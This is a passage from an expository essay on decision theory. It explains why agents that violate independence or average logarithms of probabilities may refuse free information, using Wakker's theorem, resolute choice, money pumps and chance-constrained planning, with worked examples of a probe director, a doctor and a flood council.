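At every stage, the director multiplies out the probabilities and applies the logarithm once, as reduction requires, so this aversion to information does not come from averaging logarithms. A director who instead averaged the logarithms of the chances held after the look would plan the repair from the start, because it scores −1.87 against −2.07, and would keep to that plan. But that director would pay up to $980,000 to avoid the look, because the look would lower the average logarithm. In this example, both ways of using the logarithm make free information unwelcome, but only the first leads the director to break the plan.

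The first director's objective adds the expected value of one quantity, the cost, to a curved function of the expected value of another, success. *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (Björk, Khapko and Murgoci, 2016) analyses objectives of this form in general. They break Bellman's principle, which says that the rest of a best plan is still best when the agent reaches it. Investors who trade off a portfolio's average return against its variance have the same problem, because the variance depends on the square of the expected return.

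A convex function can reverse the mistake. Suppose the director maximizes p² minus the expected cost, and the repair costs 0.005 on this scale. The best plan at the start is to look and repair only if necessary, which is worth 0.174. But if the director looks and finds the antenna jammed, raising the chance from 2% to 4% adds only 0.0012 to p², so the director abandons the repair. A sophisticated director foresees this and runs the repair without looking, even though the antenna may have opened properly. That is worth 0.171, compared with 0.168 for looking and then not repairing.

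### A report due the day after tomorrow

An agent's standard can also change from day to day. Suppose that each day a doctor maximizes the expected logarithm of the chance of recovery as it will stand the following evening. A laboratory can deliver a report on Wednesday that will show the chance to be either 15% or 1%, raising the average from 5% to 8%. The doctor can cancel the report free of charge until Tuesday evening.

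On Monday, the objective uses the chance of success as of Tuesday evening. The doctor will not have read the report by then but will still expect to, so the chance will be 8%. Its logarithm is −2.53, compared with −3.00 for the 5% chance without the report, so the doctor plans to read it. On Tuesday, the objective uses the chance as of Wednesday evening, which will be either 15% or 1%. The average logarithm is −3.25, which is lower than −3.00, so the doctor cancels.

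If treatment can wait until the weekend, a naive doctor will postpone the report on Tuesday rather than cancel it. If it is moved to Thursday, the doctor will still put the chance of recovery at 8% on Wednesday evening, which is better than either reading the report on Wednesday or never reading it. On Wednesday, the doctor moves it to Friday for the same reason. The patient is eventually treated without the report and has a 5% chance of recovery, after the doctor has put it at 8% for several days.

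The doctor's preferences between plans drift because the date moves. If the doctor always cared about the chance that would hold on Saturday evening, the report would score −3.25 and its absence −3.00 on every day of the week. With a fixed date, the agent's average today equals the average it expects to hold tomorrow, so its preferences don't drift. The doctor would then pass the test for keeping to a plan, but only by rejecting a useful report from the start.

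In their survey of the causes of inconsistency, Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo list criteria that change with the date of evaluation, as the doctor's does, and curved functions of expected values, like the director's. Another cause is a standard that depends on the agent's current circumstances, as when investors become more or less cautious as their wealth changes.

Other objectives that depart from expected utility have similar effects. In *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025), a searcher opens boxes looking for a prize and tries to minimize its greatest possible regret. When it decides to open the first box, it plans to continue until it finds the prize or runs out of boxes. But after opening an empty box, it treats the remaining boxes as a new problem and may stop early.

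Less research has examined inconsistent preferences for information itself. *Information and Temptation* (2023) suggests that such preferences would be a natural extension of theories in which people avoid news because of their anticipatory feelings.

### Wakker's theorem

The director's refusal to look is an instance of a general result. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that an agent that violates independence will always decline free information in some situation. The argument takes five steps:

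1. Suppose the agent prefers lottery b to lottery a, but prefers "a if E happens, otherwise c" to "b if E happens, otherwise c". This violates independence.
2. Before the agent chooses between the two mixtures, offer to tell it, free of charge, whether E happens.
3. If the agent accepts and E happens, it will choose b, which it prefers to a. If E does not happen, it will get c. Accepting the information is therefore the same as choosing the second mixture.
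4. If the agent declines, it will choose the first mixture.
5. The agent prefers the first mixture, so it declines.

For the director, E is the event that the antenna jammed, a is a 2% chance at no cost, b is a 4% chance at a cost of $300,000, and c is an 80% chance.

The preferences that Kahneman and Tversky found also fit this pattern. Suppose the 20% chance of 4,000 and the 25% chance of 3,000 both depend on the same first round, which a person survives with probability 25%. Someone who learned that they had survived before choosing would take the sure 3,000 over the 80% chance of 4,000, so their chance of 3,000 before the round is 25%. A person who prefers the 20% chance of 4,000 would therefore rather choose without knowing the result of the round. The disappointment-averse agent in the earlier example, which values the two gambles at 444 and 429, would pay up to about 16 to avoid learning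 the result before it chooses.

Wakker was responding to the philosopher Edward McClennen, who had rejected four defences of independence. One was that it should not matter whether the agent chooses before or after it is settled whether E occurs, because the same strategies are available either way. Maurice Allais had replied that the two situations differ, because an agent facing the whole gamble cares about features that no longer matter once part of the gamble has resolved. Wakker accepts that someone who violates independence will not be indifferent between the two situations, and adds that this person will want to choose without knowing whether E occurs.

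In his paper, Wakker answers three objections by making his assumptions explicit. The first objection is that information may do more than change the agent's probabilities. For example, it may frighten the agent or take effort to absorb. Wakker assumes that receiving information changes only the probabilities, and holds that any other effect belongs in the description of the outcomes.

The second objection is that the argument implicitly assumes dynamic consistency. That would make it useless, since Wakker regards dynamic consistency as more or less equivalent to independence. He replies that the agent only has to foresee that it will choose b. The agent need not approve of that choice in advance, and might prefer to bind itself to a if it could.

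The third objection is that people may welcome information only because it makes their decision easier to analyse. Wakker rules this out by assuming that the agent neither likes nor dislikes analysing decisions.

Wakker admits that these answers may make the argument look circular, since he can say that any reason someone gives for violating independence breaks one of his assumptions. He therefore allows that the paper may be read less as a defence of independence than as a proposal about how to set up decision theory. In a later reply to critics, he also conceded that it is somewhat trivial to observe that an agent will prefer, at the start, the preferences it has at the start.

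The practical problem remains even with this concession. The director cannot avoid it by adding fear or effort to the description of the outcomes, because the example involves neither. A careful mission planner with this objective would still give something up to keep the data hidden.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem establishes only that there is some information the agent would decline. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, points out that both mixtures must depend on the same event. Suppose the director has two probes and can continue only one mission. One probe can run the repair routine and the other cannot, and their antennas jam independently. With data on both antennas, the director could continue a probe with an open antenna 75% of the time, and use the repairable probe if both had jammed. The overall chance of success would be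 61%, and the objective would be −0.57, much better than −0.89, so the director would want data on both antennas despite refusing data on one.

In the same commentaries, David Kelsey raises the case of a person who may carry a gene that causes death at around 40. Even if a test would change none of their decisions, this person might not want it because they do not want to live with the knowledge. Wakker's argument seems to imply that this is irrational. Wakker replies that a person should be indifferent if the knowledge affects no later action or utility, but he suspects that it does affect utility in Kelsey's example. A director who dreads bad news could make the same defence, but it would not explain the $126,000, which comes entirely from the logarithm and the cost of the repair.

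Another commentator, Irving LaValle, notes that violating independence makes planning harder in practice. An agent that satisfies independence can cut a tree off at a convenient point and replace everything after it with a single value. This doesn't work for an agent that violates independence, because the value of one branch depends on the others. For example, the repair looks worthwhile to the director when the tree contains only the jammed antenna, but not when it also contains the open antenna and its 80% chance. To plan reliably, such an agent has to compare complete plans for everything that might matter to it.

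Wakker also assumes reduction, meaning that the agent multiplies out the probabilities of mixed lotteries. An agent that does not do this can welcome all information without satisfying independence. In *Preference for Information and Dynamic Consistency*, Grant, Kajii and Polak give conditions under which an agent keeps to its plans and always prefers more informative signals, and these conditions imply neither independence nor reduction. For example, an agent that maximizes the average of p², where p is its chance of success as judged on a fixed date, never declines evidence and never departs from its plan, although it may give something up for evidence that won't affect its actions.

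Hill gives a different defence of agents that judge each option by the worst of several probability distributions. If the tree contains the information the agent expects, Hill finds that such an agent will reject further information only if it interferes with other information the agent was expecting. That interference is a disadvantage, so refusing the information may be reasonable. This defence requires the agent's initial preferences to agree with those it expects to have later. The director's initial preferences conflict with the later ones even when the tree is exactly the one the director has in mind.

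### Why learning everything is different

An agent that refuses partial information may still welcome complete information. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, credits Edward Schlee with a weak dominance condition under which complete information never has negative value. An agent that knows everything can choose the best available outcome in every case. If replacing an outcome with a better one in some cases never makes the whole plan worse, the agent cannot lose by learning everything.

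Suppose the data could show how the mission would end with and without the repair. Of every 100 missions with a jammed antenna, 2 would succeed anyway, 2 would succeed only with the repair, and 96 would fail regardless. The director would pay for the repair only in the 2 cases where it would change the outcome. The overall chance of success would still rise from 41% to 42%, but the expected cost would fall from 0.15 to 0.003. The director would therefore pay up to about $21,000 to learn everything, even though the same director would pay up to $126,000 to avoid learning only whether the antenna jammed.

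The dominance condition matters because an agent that uses logarithms may not meet it. Suppose the repair cost $3 million. A director who learned that the mission would fail without it would still pay, preferring success at that cost to failure at no cost, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Judged from the start, however, making these repairs in the 1% of missions that need them lowers the value of the plan. They would add 0.024 to the logarithm and $0.030 million to the expected cost, so complete information would be worth about −$6,000.

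Rank-dependent utility meets the condition, because replacing any outcome with a better one never lowers the value of a gamble. A rule that judges each option by its lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions also meets it. Iskandar notes that under this rule, the best policy with complete information is the same whichever distribution is correct. With only partial information, the best response may depend on the distribution, so the same argument does not apply.

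Schlee's result is compatible with the infinite penalty that an agent puts on a perfect test when it averages ln p over what it might learn, because the two results concern different prizes. Schlee's result is about agents that care about final outcomes. If a perfect test changes no treatment, the same patients recover with or without it, so such an agent should give it a value of zero.

For an agent that averages ln p, the prize is the probability it will assign to recovery after the test. If the chance of recovery is 10%, a perfect test will probably lower it to zero. Schlee's condition does not protect the agent, because the test does not improve the prize in every case.

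### What an outsider could charge

An agent that departs from its own plans may pay for things it could have had for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, examines such cases as evidence that the agent's preferences are irrational. The test is fair only if the agent knows in advance every offer it will receive, since losing money to someone better informed is not a sign of irrationality.

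The table shows the most an outsider could charge in the two examples if the doctor also counts $1 million as one unit of cost.

| | Naive agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|
| Director | $126,000 to cancel a repair contract, then $393,000 to restore it if the antenna has jammed | $126,000 to keep the antenna's condition secret |
| Doctor | $470,000 for each day's delay of the report | $470,000 for a report that nobody can cancel |

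Suppose the naive director starts with a contract to repair the antenna for $300,000 if it has jammed. By the director's initial standard, this contract lowers the objective by 0.126, so the director pays the outsider to cancel it. If the antenna turns out to have jammed, the repair is then worth 0.693, and the director will pay up to $393,000 on top of its normal price. The mission has the same chance of success as under the original contract, but the director has lost the first fee either way, and both fees if the antenna jammed. On average, the outsider collects about $323,000.

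A sophisticated director will not pay for a cancellation that will not last, but will still pay to stay ignorant. Gustafsson describes a similar case in which the agent pays at the start to avoid a later offer it knows it would accept. If the agent declined both offers, it would get the same result without paying. But paying is sensible given what the agent will do later, so Gustafsson blames the agent's preferences rather than its first choice. The argument also needs few assumptions about the agent's confidence in itself, because the agent makes no further choices after paying.

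The naive doctor loses money by paying to postpone the report. On Tuesday, the objective is −3.00 if the doctor cancels the report for free and −2.53 if the doctor moves it to Thursday. The doctor will therefore pay up to 0.47 units to postpone it, and the same again on Wednesday. A sophisticated doctor knows on Monday that the report will never arrive if it can be cancelled. That doctor will pay up to $470,000 to guarantee delivery, because on Monday an 8% chance is worth that much more than a 5% chance. If nobody sells such a guarantee, the sophisticated doctor's patient has a 5% chance of recovery, the same as the naive doctor's patient.

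Foresight therefore makes an agent harder to exploit, but does not let it carry out the plan it wanted. Björk and colleagues treat a sophisticated agent's choices as a game in which the agent at each moment is a separate player. In an equilibrium of this game, no player can gain by acting differently if the later players keep to their strategies. Björk and colleagues prove that the agent's problem is equivalent to another problem in which earlier and later preferences do not conflict. An observer who saw only the director's refusal to look might therefore never guess that it came from such a conflict.

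Zhang's *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?* (2023) shows that such an equilibrium can be bad for every player. In one example, the only equilibrium is to do nothing, although another plan would have a lower cost at every moment before the end. Two prisoners who cannot trust each other may have to accept such a result, but Zhang sees no reason for a single agent to treat its later self as an opponent.

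A naive agent can do just as badly. In Zhang's other example, an agent wants its effort at each future moment to be twice the time between now and then. It always wants to do nothing now and more later, so if it is naive it never does anything. A schedule that started high and fell steadily to zero would miss the target by a sixth less than doing nothing, measured from any date. The director and the doctor could likewise avoid every charge in the table by resolute choice, which means carrying out the plan that was best at the start, if they could ignore their later preferences.

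## Judging the defences of an agent that refuses information

The director and the doctor would avoid every charge if they could ignore their later preferences, but people who study rational choice disagree about whether they should ignore them. Some think refusing free evidence proves that the agent's objective is irrational. Others keep the objective but change how the agent reasons after it sees the evidence, and others defend the refusal.

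### The case against refusing

Howard Raiffa gave the basic intuition in a 1968 example, which Lotito retells in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If you draw an orange ball, you get a fixed prize, and if you draw a white one, you choose between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 someone asks what you will choose if the ball is white. At 9:00 you draw a white ball, and at 9:05 you choose. Raiffa asked whether your choice should depend on the prize for orange, and whether your answer at 8:55 should differ from your choice at 9:05.

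Anyone who answers no to both questions has to give up the common preferences in Allais's example. Your two plans match one of Allais's pairs if the orange balls pay $1 million, and the other if they pay nothing. People usually take the certain million from the first pair and the chance of $5 million from the second, so they are letting the orange prize affect what they would do with a white ball.

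The economist Peter Hammond turned this intuition into a theorem. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, begins with what he calls an almost unquestioned hypothesis of decision theory, that people value acts by their consequences. The philosopher Isaac Levi writes that Hammond hoped to resolve much of the controversy over independence by drawing out what this hypothesis implies. The argument needs three premises:

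1. The agent has some way of behaving in every finite decision tree.
2. At any point in a tree, the agent behaves as it would if the tree began there.
3. If two trees make the same consequences possible, the agent's behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, however the trees arrange the choices and chance events.

Independence follows from comparing two decision trees. In the first, chance moves before the agent does. With probability λ the agent chooses between a and b, and otherwise it gets c. In the second, the agent moves first and chooses between "a with probability λ, otherwise c" and "b with probability λ, otherwise c". If the agent would pick b in a direct choice between a and b, it also picks b on reaching that choice in the first tree. The second tree makes the same consequences possible, so the agent must pick the mixture containing b there too. If small enough changes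 in probability never reverse a strict preference, the agent must also maximize expected utility.

The space-probe director violates these premises by planning not to repair a jammed antenna and then ordering the repair. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) later restates the standard as avoiding consequences that an agent could have predicted it would regret.

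Wakker proved that every violation of independence leads to a refusal of free information in some situation. He proposed rejecting any theory of how people ought to choose that permits such refusals, which would rule out theories that reject independence. David Kelsey, commenting on the proposal, found it attractive but thought the requirement should follow from more basic assumptions rather than be one itself. He also pointed out that some refusals are sensible. For example, someone may decline a cancer test because a positive result would prevent them from buying medical insurance. This example does not count against Wakker, because the result would take away an option, but it shows that the requirement needs careful limits.

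Sobel accepted that Wakker had found a serious challenge to people who violate independence, but drew a more cautious lesson from it. A person with Allais's preferences could decline information for reasons they considered fully rational, given their attitude to risk. Anyone inclined to approve of that attitude should therefore reconsider the arguments that declining free information is always unreasonable. Wakker's theorem shows that violating independence and declining free information must be judged alike, but not whether they are reasonable.

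### Risks the agent has already run

Raiffa and Hammond both assume that an agent makes a later choice as if nothing had come before it. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects this assumption and illustrates why with a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. This preference violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good options to be exactly as good as each of them.

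Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then reminds their mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss. If their mother treated the situation as a fresh start, she would have to agree, and the losing child could make the same demand after every toss. Machina expects her to tell Benjamin that he has had his chance.

The first toss still matters to her after it is over. In Machina's view, a risk that an agent has borne is gone in the sense of "consumed", not in the sense of "irrelevant". An agent that reasons this way makes every later choice by applying its original objective to the whole original gamble, including the branches it did not reach. After learning that the antenna has jammed, the director would still compare −1.02 for repairing it with −0.89 for leaving it alone, and so would leave it alone, as planned. Looking at the data would do no harm,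 so the director would have no reason to pay to avoid it.

Critics object that the agent's choice depends on outcomes that can no longer occur. The director leaves the antenna alone because the mission would have had an 80% chance of success if it had opened. If that chance had been only 8%, the objective would have been −2.96 with the repair and −3.00 without it, so the director would have ordered the repair. Two directors with identical jammed probes and identical prices would act differently because one had lost a more promising mission. To predict whether a director would order the repair, an engineer would have to know the mission's chance of success with a working antenna.

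The agent also has to decide where its history begins. Suppose the launch had an even chance of destroying the probe. A plan made before the launch would include the repair at any price up to about $96,000, because the director was less likely to have to pay, while a plan made after the launch would include it only up to about $48,000. At a price of $70,000, the decision depends on which date counts as the start, although the choice of date changes nothing about the probe.

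Machina's rule also makes the logarithm matter less in later choices. Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, prove that an agent with smooth preferences that follows such a rule comes arbitrarily close to maximizing expected utility after a sufficiently unlikely event. If the antenna had only one chance in a thousand of jamming, and it jammed, the director would then pay about $25,000 to raise the chance of success from 2% to 4%, and about $500,000 to raise it from 40% to 80%. Both work out to $12,500 per percentage point, as if success were worth $1.25 million. Any detailed history is improbable, so an agent that followed the rule for long enough would make most of its decisions this way.

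The mother's behaviour is easier to accept than the director's, and a related example suggests why. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a 1967 case from the economist Peter Diamond, in which a decision-maker can give a good to Robbie, give it to Bobbie or toss a coin. They argue that a 50% chance of a good may be worth more than half the value of the good itself. It is then reasonable to give both people a chance, even though only one will receive the good. Benjamin's mother treated him fairly by giving him a chance, even though he lost. Nobody owed the space probe a fair chance, and the 80% chance it might have had benefits no one now.

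A defender of expected utility can accept the mother's choice by describing the outcomes more fully. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" may be a better outcome than "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her". If so, the mother doesn't violate independence. Irving LaValle, who also commented on Wakker's paper, suspected that people are tempted to violate independence mostly when they have defined the outcomes badly. Wakker sympathized, but took seriously Machina's warning that outcomes described so fully become unmanageable.

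### Carrying out a plan one no longer prefers

Edward McClennen's *resolute choice* leads to the same behaviour in a different way. A problem that Hammond described in 1976 shows how it differs from other ways of choosing. A person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and stop before it does any harm. Never starting would be second best, and addiction would be worst. After taking the drug, however, they will prefer to continue. A naive person starts and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated one foresees this and never starts. A resolute person starts and then stops, as planned.

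Lotito considers Machina's and McClennen's agents substantially equivalent in how they act. They differ in what they want when they have to decide on the repair. Machina's director no longer wants it, because the lost mission still counts. McClennen's director may want it very much, because it would double the chance of success at an acceptable price, but doesn't order it. Either director can look at the data without loss.

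The main objection to resolute choice is that it requires an agent to act against its present preference. Ye explains that many philosophers who write about the value of evidence think a rational agent should choose by its current values and disregard earlier plans. In defence of resolute choice, it seems inconsistent to decide that "if this happens, do a" is the best plan and then not do a when it happens. Resolute choice also faces a practical difficulty in the case of the addict, since a person who could simply resolve to stop would hardly count as addicted.

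In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak traces the disagreement to two views of what an agent is. On the first, which fits sophisticated choice, an agent is a series of momentary selves. The present self can offer later selves incentives or remove some of their options, but it cannot choose for them, just as it cannot choose for other people. On the second, which makes resolute choice more natural, the agent is a single person extended over time who chooses whole plans.

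These two views give different answers to an objection by the philosopher Rachael Briggs. The rank-dependent agent from Allais's example, with r(p) = p², values the certain million at 1 and the gamble at 0.990. Suppose that before it chooses, someone offers it a payment worth 0.005 to learn whether it is in the 11% of cases where the choice matters. If it learns that it is, it will prefer the gamble, which is then worth 1.65. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to taking the gamble plus the payment, which the agent now values at 0.995. A sophisticated agent declines and takes the million. But it could have accepted the payment, listened to the information and still taken the million, which would have been worth 1.005.

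Briggs argues that this better course was available because the agent could take every step. Buchak replies that it was not available to any momentary self, because the first self could not make the second one take the million. Two people can likewise reach a result that both like less than another, even though each responded sensibly to what the other would do, and on the usual view neither is irrational. If the selves can commit to a joint plan, the agent can be resolute and collect the payment.

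This reply defends the agent at each moment against the charge of irrationality, but it helps little if the agent can commit to a plan in advance. A space agency can disable the repair command or write its policy into the mission rules before anyone looks at the data. The better course is then available even on Buchak's first view, so paying to keep the data hidden would be a waste.

### Evidence that misleads

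The defences so far have removed the refusal, but Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that refusing can be rational as a means to the agent's ends, because evidence may mislead and the possible gains do not always offset that risk. As Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, evidence misleads an agent in practice if it gives the agent good reason to do something that turns out worse than what it would have done otherwise. Almost any evidence that might change a decision carries this risk. The chance of being guided to something better always outweighs the risk for an expected-utility maximizer, but it may not for an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

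Ye gives an example with two lotteries and an agent that uses the rank-dependent formula with r(p) = p². The payoffs are in units of utility.

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) | Value at the start | Value if state 3 is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.278 | 1.111 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.139 | 1.222 |

The value of lottery 2 at the start is −1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)², or 0.139. Lottery 1 has no payoff below zero and is worth (1/2)² + (1/6)², or 0.278, so without evidence the agent picks lottery 1.

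Suppose a free experiment can reveal whether state 3 holds. If state 3 holds, both lotteries pay nothing and the choice is irrelevant. If it doesn't, the probabilities of states 1 and 2 double to 1/3 and 2/3. The weight on winning 4 then quadruples from 1/9 to 4/9, while the weight on the worst payoff rises less, from 0.31 to 0.56, so the agent now prefers lottery 2. Doing the experiment therefore gives the agent lottery 2's payoffs in every state. It values those at only 0.139 beforehand, so it declines the experiment.

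The experiment misleads this agent in state 1, where switching turns a payoff of 2 into a loss of 1. In state 2, switching turns 1 into 4. The agent stands to lose 3 with probability 1/6 or gain 3 with probability 1/3. An expected-utility maximizer would have picked lottery 2 from the start, with an average payoff of 1.17 against 0.67, and would not have needed the experiment. The cautious agent refuses the experiment because switching could leave it with the worst payoff in the table.

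Buchak's diagnosis makes the refusal understandable, but it is only as convincing as the case for giving bad outcomes extra weight. Someone who thinks a rational agent should count the loss of 3 and the gain of 3 equally will say that the agent has a bad reason for fearing the experiment. The diagnosis also doesn't explain why the agent's attitude should change between the start and the moment of choice. Once the experiment has ruled out state 3, the same cautious agent considers the switch to lottery 2 correct.

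Buchak's distinction between practical and epistemic rationality allows a compromise. A cautious agent might have practical reasons to avoid evidence and still fall short as an inquirer, whose aim is to have accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow show that this compromise fails if an inquirer is also allowed to be cautious about accuracy.

They score a belief by how close its probability is to the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. They also require an agent to expect its current probability to score better than any other, because otherwise it would have a reason to change its mind without new evidence. The usual score is the negative of the squared distance from the truth. It meets this requirement for an agent that takes ordinary averages, but not for one with r(p) = p². For that agent, they divide the squared distance by the larger of x and 1 − x, where x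 is the probability the agent gives the claim.

Suppose the agent is 65% confident of a claim, and free evidence is equally likely to raise that confidence to 70% or lower it to 60%. The table shows how its belief would score in each case, where 0 is a perfect score.

| Case | Probability | Score with the evidence | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence would rise, claim false | 15% | −0.700 | −0.650 |
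| Confidence would fall, claim false | 20% | −0.600 | −0.650 |
| Confidence would fall, claim true | 30% | −0.267 | −0.188 |
| Confidence would rise, claim true | 35% | −0.129 | −0.188 |

With r(p) = p², the agent values seeing the evidence at −0.470 and not seeing it at −0.455, so by its own standard it does better not to look. In the first case, the evidence makes a bad belief worse, and the agent gives that case extra weight. An ordinary agent with the usual score would look, because looking raises its average score from −0.2275 to −0.2250.

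Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that every cautious agent of Buchak's kind with a smooth r faces some such case. The evidence in these cases is fairly weak. The agent would take a test that settled whether the claim was true, because it would guarantee a perfect score. They leave open whether to accept avoiding evidence in these cases or to treat the result as a reason to reject this kind of caution.

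### Why more evidence cannot hurt a resolute agent

Ye proposes a principle that people on both sides can accept. Suppose an agent can choose between two free experiments, one more informative than the other. Suppose also that the agent is certain that, after either experiment, it will follow the plan that was best at the start among those the experiment makes possible. Then it should prefer the more informative experiment, or at least not prefer the other one. Doing no experiment counts as the least informative choice.

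Evidence adds options. Without a forecast, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can either take it or leave it. With a forecast, they can also take it only when rain is predicted, or only when dry weather is. A more accurate forecast makes more patterns of behaviour possible, even though these options stay the same. For example, someone with a forecast that is right 90% of the time, in both rainy and dry weather, can carry an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and only 10% of dry ones, which they couldn't do with a forecast that is right 80% of the time.

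However, a person whose forecasts are 90% accurate can imitate someone whose forecasts are 80% accurate by reversing a randomly chosen eighth of them. More generally, in Blackwell's comparison of experiments, an agent with the more informative experiment can add noise to do everything it could have done with the less informative one. Its best plan is therefore at least as good as its best plan with the less informative experiment, if the same standard ranks all the plans.

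A sophisticated agent has trouble with that last condition. The agent in the lottery example can do the experiment and still choose lottery 1, which keeps the value of 0.278. It refuses the experiment only because it expects to judge by a new standard afterwards and switch. A resolute agent does not switch, so the experiment does it no harm.

The principle covers cases that Good's theorem doesn't, because it requires neither expected utility nor correct updating. The observer of the one-handed clock, who takes the wrong bet after every glance, could plan to bet against whatever they come to believe. If they interpret what they see correctly 80% of the time, this plan earns 20 cents on average, while following their new beliefs loses 40 cents. The principle does require that adding options never makes an unacceptable option acceptable. Most alternatives to expected utility satisfy this, but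 some theories of regret do not, because a new option can change how much an agent would regret choosing the others.

Ye's principle does not require a rational agent to be resolute, so it does not imply that a sophisticated agent is irrational if it avoids the data. Campbell-Moore and Salow remark that resolute choice preserves the value of evidence somewhat trivially, since the agent can look at the evidence and then act as if it had not. For example, if the director is resolute, the data have zero value, because the best plan is not to repair the antenna whatever the data show.

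### Which defences carry over to log-odds

An agent that multiplies out its probabilities, applies log-odds once and pays no costs needs no defence, because it makes the same choices as an agent that maximizes p. When there are costs, as there are for the director, Machina's rule and resolute choice both stop the agent from refusing information. Buchak's diagnosis fits less well. The data lead the director to make a repair that is wasted in 98 of every 100 missions with a jammed antenna. This happens because the price the director will pay for an extra success rises from about $2.4 million at the start to about $35 million after a jam, not because the director gives bad outcomes extra weight.

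An agent that averages ln p or log-odds over what it might learn is in a different position. The doctor's free test for three strains would raise the average chance of recovery from 5% to 8%, but under ln p, taking the test scores −3.25 and refusing it scores −3.00. Resolute choice cannot help, because refusing the test is this doctor's best plan from the start. Taking the test and resolving to prescribe drug A whatever the result would score only −3.65, since the results would still spread out the chances of recovery. Ye's principle doesn't apply, because it assumes that the agent cares only about what it does and how things turn out, not about what it learns.

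Under Machina's rule, the doctor would order the test instead of refusing it. The doctor would evaluate the original gamble as a whole, applying the logarithm once, to the overall chance of 8%. This gives −2.53, which is better than −3.00.

Buchak's defence fails in the simplest case, the blood test for a patient who has already had the only treatment. No decision depends on the result, so the result cannot lead anyone to a worse decision, yet an agent that averages ln p rates taking the test 0.676 lower than not taking it. The epistemic defence also fails. Campbell-Moore and Salow's cautious inquirer would welcome a perfect test because it wants its probability to be accurate. An agent that averages ln p wants its probability to be high, and treats the same test as infinitely bad.

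All these defences concern agents that care about final outcomes or accurate beliefs. An agent that merely dislikes a lower probability of success needs a separate justification for refusing information. Dread of bad news may be one, as in Kelsey's example of the fatal gene. But dread would not justify refusing a test on a patient's behalf if the patient would never hear the result.

Bradley and Stefánsson hold that people can reasonably value objective chances, as distinct from degrees of belief, for their own sake, with each additional percentage point worth less than the one before. Their view favours ordering the test, although it looks like a more promising justification for refusing it. Suppose the patient's strain fixes the physical chance of recovery on each drug. If the doctor prescribes drug A without a test, that chance is already 15%, 3% or 1%, whether or not anybody knows which,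 and the average of its logarithm is −3.65. With the test, the doctor can match the drug to the strain, and the average rises to −3.25. The average log-odds also rise, from −3.60 to −3.16. The doctor refuses the test only when they apply the logarithm to their own estimate of the chance, and a higher estimate does not itself help the patient.

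## Setting a minimum success chance as a constraint

Many planners fix a minimum success chance, such as 90%, and look for the cheapest plan that reaches it, a method called *chance-constrained planning*. Charnes and Cooper devised it in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) for decisions made in sequence under uncertainty, and planners have since used it to clean up aquifers, manage air quality and steer robots.

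A floor of this kind is a transformed objective with a cost attached. If the floor is α and a plan costs c, the planner maximizes g(p) − c, where

g(p) = 0 if p ≥ α, and g(p) = −∞ if p < α.

The function is a step. Success above the floor earns nothing extra, and no saving can make up for falling below it.

Suppose a town council faces one flood season, which has a 90% chance of being mild and a 10% chance of being severe. Sandbags cost $1 million and keep the town dry only in a mild season. A temporary barrier costs $10 million and keeps it dry in either. The council wants at least a 90% chance of a dry town at the lowest cost, so it buys sandbags.

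A forecaster then offers to tell the council for free which kind of season is coming. If the council still requires a 90% chance of success after hearing the forecast, it will buy sandbags for a mild season and rent the barrier for a severe one, when sandbags have no chance of working. The expected cost rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or $1.9 million, so the council would pay up to $900,000 not to hear the forecast.

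The forecast would also raise the chance that the town stays dry from 90% to 100%, but this doesn't count toward the objective. A council that assigned a dollar cost to a flood would want the forecast if that cost were more than $9 million.

### A floor after every forecast

Like the doctor who averaged logarithms, the council averages g over the possible forecasts. If even one forecast leaves the success chance below 90%, the average is minus infinity. To avoid this, the council must reach a success chance of at least 90% after every possible forecast.

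Less accurate forecasts can be better or worse for the council than a perfect one.

| Forecast | Chance of renting the barrier | Expected cost | Chance of a dry town |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $1.00 million | 90% |
| Catches half of severe seasons, no false alarms | 5% | $1.45 million | 95% |
| Perfect | 10% | $1.90 million | 100% |
| Right 80% of the time in either kind of season | 26% | $3.34 million | 98% |
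| Right 51% of the time in either kind of season | 49% | $5.43 million | 95% |

The last forecast is barely more accurate than a coin toss, yet it multiplies the expected cost by more than five. Without a forecast, sandbags have exactly the required 90% chance of working. A warning from this forecaster lowers that chance to 89.6%, so sandbags no longer meet the constraint. If the minimum were 89%, the same forecast would not raise the expected cost.

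Iskandar shows that free information can have negative value once an agent loses the option of doing the same thing whatever it learns. The minimum success chance removes that option, because the council is not allowed to buy sandbags after a warning.

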